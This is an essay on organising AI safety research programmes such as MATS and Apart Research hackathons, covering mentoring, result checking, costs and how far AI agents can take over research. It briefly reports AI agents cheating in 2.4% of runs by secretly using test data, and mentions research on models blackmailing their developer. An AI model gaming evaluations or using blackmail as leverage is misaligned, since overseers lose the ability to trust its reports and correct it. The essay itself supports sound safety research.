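Good mentors are scarce, and MATS's 23 interviews suggest that employers therefore mainly hire people who need little supervision. A few larger organisations had enough supervisors but faced internal limits on headcount. These findings are impressions rather than measurements, and they come from organisations that MATS chose.

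MATS's 100 or so mentors supervise little more than one fellow each, while the Mexican hackathon hubs had six mentors for 19 teams. An organiser who can't find more mentors has to ration their time, which is probably most useful at the start, when an experienced researcher can reject a bad question, and near the end, when they can spot an error. Research managers, who help fellows plan their work and keep to a schedule, can provide much of the remaining support. After the winter 2023–24 programme, the median mentor said that research managers had saved them four productive hours and helped them get 10% more done. For 100 mentors, that would be 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's work, which is helpful but not enough to let a programme take twice as many fellows.

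### Check, deliver and ask again

A second team should check any result that someone might use, and should write its own code to compute the number that matters. Kanke reran every experiment on a fresh machine with the original code, which can expose a made-up result but not a bug. One check is no guarantee, because even the best teams in the 2024 replication experiment missed most of the known errors. The organiser should pay for several checks when the decision is expensive or dangerous.

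The form of the result depends on who needs it. The head of training needs the measured difference, the agreed threshold and a script to run on the company's own model. A minister's adviser needs a page or two that starts with a recommendation. *Emerging Technology*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes policymakers who are eager to act on AI but lack the time, technical knowledge and staff to develop policies. FAS responded with a six-month, part-time fellowship in which experts learn to work with policymakers directly. People MATS interviewed thought that working inside a real policy process prepared trainees far better than writing a policy project alone, although MATS spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research.

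Six months later, the organiser should ask the decision-maker whether they read the result before choosing, what they did, and what they would have done without it. By then most company decisions have been made, but people still remember them. A second call at eighteen months allows for slower bodies such as legislatures and standards committees. Some decision-makers will exaggerate the result's influence out of politeness to the team, so the organiser should compare their answers with the original note. The organiser should also publish how many results nobody used, so that outsiders can calculate a success rate.

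### Who should choose the question

| Source of the question | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's idea | Most room for originality | Often nobody is waiting for the answer |
| Mentor's pitch | An expert thinks it is feasible and will supervise it | Less independence from the host |
| Outside decision-maker's request | Someone has a use for the answer | Narrowness |

Participants' ideas are hard to judge, even for experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only strong preferences. An organiser could easily copy this by having two researchers score the proposals separately and then talk. Agreement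 doesn't prove that they are right, but some of the initial disagreement came from misreading a proposal, which a short conversation can fix.

The projects a mentor pitches usually reflect the host's priorities. Anthropic says its fellows work on questions aligned with its research priorities. These have included subjects embarrassing to the company, such as blackmail by its own models, but it seems less likely to offer a project on whether to delay its next release.

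A host can also control what researchers may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to confidential material and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. Fellowship hosts could give fellows the same right in writing.

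A project that starts from an outside request already has a user, but decision-makers mostly ask about options they already know. They would probably not have commissioned a study of whether one model can pass a preference for owls to another through number sequences. The requester may also want something other than an answer. Apart Research, for example, had participants test the interpretability tools of a partner company, Goodfire. Such an event can help the company without informing any decision about safety.

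Requests from people who will use the results suit hackathons best, because a team can't find a user and do the research in the same weekend. A fellowship has time to develop a participant's idea and then look for someone who needs it. Even a programme built around decisions should keep some places for participants' own ideas, since they are a likely source of findings that nobody thought to ask for.

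### A paper or an answer

A decision-maker may get more from a null result, a replication or a two-page memo than from a finished first-author paper, but fellows have good reasons to want the paper. At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, over 60% of participants still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment.

Suppose the team working for the developer finds by week five that the trait doesn't spread under the planned settings. Once a second team confirms this, the head of training can go ahead. To turn the result into a strong paper, the first team would have to test more models and traits and explain why its result differs from earlier studies. That could take months, and if the team held the result back until the paper was ready, it would miss the deadline.

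Serving the decision-maker can also make the training worse. A newcomer who spends ten weeks rerunning another team's experiment learns to be careful but gets little practice at choosing problems. The people MATS interviewed thought research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and scope projects well, was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach.

Organisers can reduce the conflict by having the team deliver the memo first and write the paper afterwards. They can give authorship to the people who check a result. They can also ask mentors for a structured evaluation of each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence, which employers requested in the MATS interviews. Employers rely heavily on references from researchers they know, so a paper may matter less for getting a job in AI safety than fellows think. It still matters for fellows who are applying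 for a PhD or working with a little-known mentor.

### What a changed decision might cost

Apart Research's stated costs allow a rough budget. One hackathon ($12,500), ten Studio places ($10,000) and three Fellowship places ($15,000) come to $37,500. If each of the three fellows finishes a project, then:

cost per changed decision = total cost / (finished projects × chance that each changes a decision)

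This is $37,500 / 0.3, or $125,000, with a 10% chance, and about $42,000 with a 30% chance. Both percentages are invented, and documented cases are so rare that the true chance could be closer to 1%.

The budget also leaves out participants' and mentors' time. The table adds some of it, counting five months of full-time work by three fellows at $5,000 a month each (the stipend MATS offered for autumn 2026) and 25 hours of work by each of 300 hackathon participants at $30 an hour.

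| Chance that a project changes a decision | 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser's costs only | $1.25 million | $125,000 | $42,000 |
| With fellows' time | $3.75 million | $375,000 | $125,000 |
| With hackathon participants' time as well | $11.25 million | $1.13 million | $375,000 |

The last row is too harsh in one respect, because most participants come partly to learn or enjoy themselves. It still leaves out mentors and the Studio teams.

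The first two stages cost $22,500 of the $37,500. An organiser who recruited three equally good fellows by application would spend only $15,000 on places. If the only goal is to change decisions, the hackathon and Studio must make the fellows' projects at least 2.5 times as likely to change one to be worth their cost. They may well be worth it for training, since hundreds of people get to try research for the first time.

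Checking and follow-up look cheap by comparison. If spending an extra $5,000 on a second team and calls to decision-makers raised the chance of changing a decision from 10% to just over 11%, the cost per changed decision would stay the same, and any larger increase would lower it.

### What AI agents leave for people to do

AI agents can now run most of the experiments in a sprint, and on some problems they also plan them better than experts do. Jaffe and Sherburn tested planning separately from coding. On eight AI research tasks, a person or a model decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out. The standard for each task was the best attempt by any of the human experts, 24 in all. The comparison uses a compute multiplier:

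compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needs / GPU time the model needs to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the expert's computing time. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

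Each task had a fixed problem and a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, its multiplier on four tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. Many safety questions have no existing score, so devising one is a good use of a team's time.

The strongest experts were also better at recognising noise. They first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. None of the 540 model submissions the study classified had a wholly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the study doesn't show that people are more inventive under these conditions.

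Agents can also make progress on safety problems that have good measures. Chen and colleagues, whose lead author was an Anthropic fellow, set agents to work on ten failures, such as deception and flattery. Experienced researchers had proposed fixes for seven of them, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, while each researcher had to submit an idea without seeing any results. But giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their performance, and people contributed mainly by choosing what to measure.

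Agents are still weak at choosing between research ideas. In Kanke's study, six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments, of which AI judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new. When an agent chose the best of its set of five, it picked the judges' favourite 38% of the time. That was better than the 20% expected from a random pick, but no better than taking the experiment the agent had written first. When Baig and colleagues asked models to choose between safety proposals, Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

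Hackathon teams often design evaluations, and this also seems a poor task to hand over completely to AI agents. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues included it in METR's latest tests (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found a similar pattern across a whole project. Agents' decisions matched those of human researchers fairly well in writing up findings (0.65 on its scale) but poorly in designing experiments (0.36) and generating ideas (0.29). These scores probably understate what the agents can do, because an agent's idea can differ from a researcher's without being worse.

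Experiments have become so cheap that reading the results is the harder part. In Kanke's study, a single agent's set of five experiments cost about $15 to propose and run. If a hackathon team could spend its $400 of computing this way, it would get about 130 experiments, and reading each one for ten minutes would take 22 hours. Agents may also cheat. Chen and colleagues caught them doing so in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using test data. At that rate, the team would have to find about three such experiments among its 130.

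Agents could therefore review the literature and reproduce the basic result before the weekend. On Friday the team would settle the measure and the threshold with the decision-maker, and agents would run experiments overnight. People would spend Saturday repeating the most important result and looking for errors and cheating. They would write the memo on Sunday. The second team should use a different model or check the main steps by hand, because similar agents may overlook the same things. For one of Kanke's papers, all eight agents built on the four larger models proposed the same experiment first.

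Organisers also have to adjust the size of the question as models improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, found that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A difference that large could determine who wins a hackathon, so every team should have the same model.

AI agents don't solve the shortage of mentors and may make it worse, because a newcomer with ten agents can produce a lot of work that only an experienced person can judge. The people MATS interviewed said senior engineers use AI tools far more effectively than juniors, who often accept bad code without question.

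### When time may be short

If AI is about to transform research, a useful answer next month may be worth more than training a researcher who will be senior in five years. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz notes that, on a simple extrapolation, AI that fully drives its own improvement is less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

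As a rough calculation, suppose a newcomer will start useful work in a year and continue for ten years, but each year there is a 30% chance that human safety research stops making a difference. The newcomer's expected useful work falls from ten years to about 2.3, while a result that arrives in three months keeps about 91% of its expected value. If the yearly chance is 10%, the newcomer's expected useful work is 5.9 years. Short timelines therefore strongly favour quick answers, but training still has value.

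Training can also bring benefits quickly. *Building the field of AI safety* argues that an hour spent recruiting and training people may enable many hours of direct work. That multiplier could outweigh a high yearly risk, especially if trainees start work within months. The multiplier is smaller if many trainees would have entered the field anyway, or if they have to wait for a mentor to have time for them.

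The choice of skills matters more when time is short. People who can check AI agents' work and decide what to ask them are useful straight away. Models may catch up with people on research judgement, as they already have on planning experiments for well-defined problems. Knowing how a particular ministry or company makes its decisions, and having responsive contacts there, will probably stay valuable for longer than knowing how to tune a training run.
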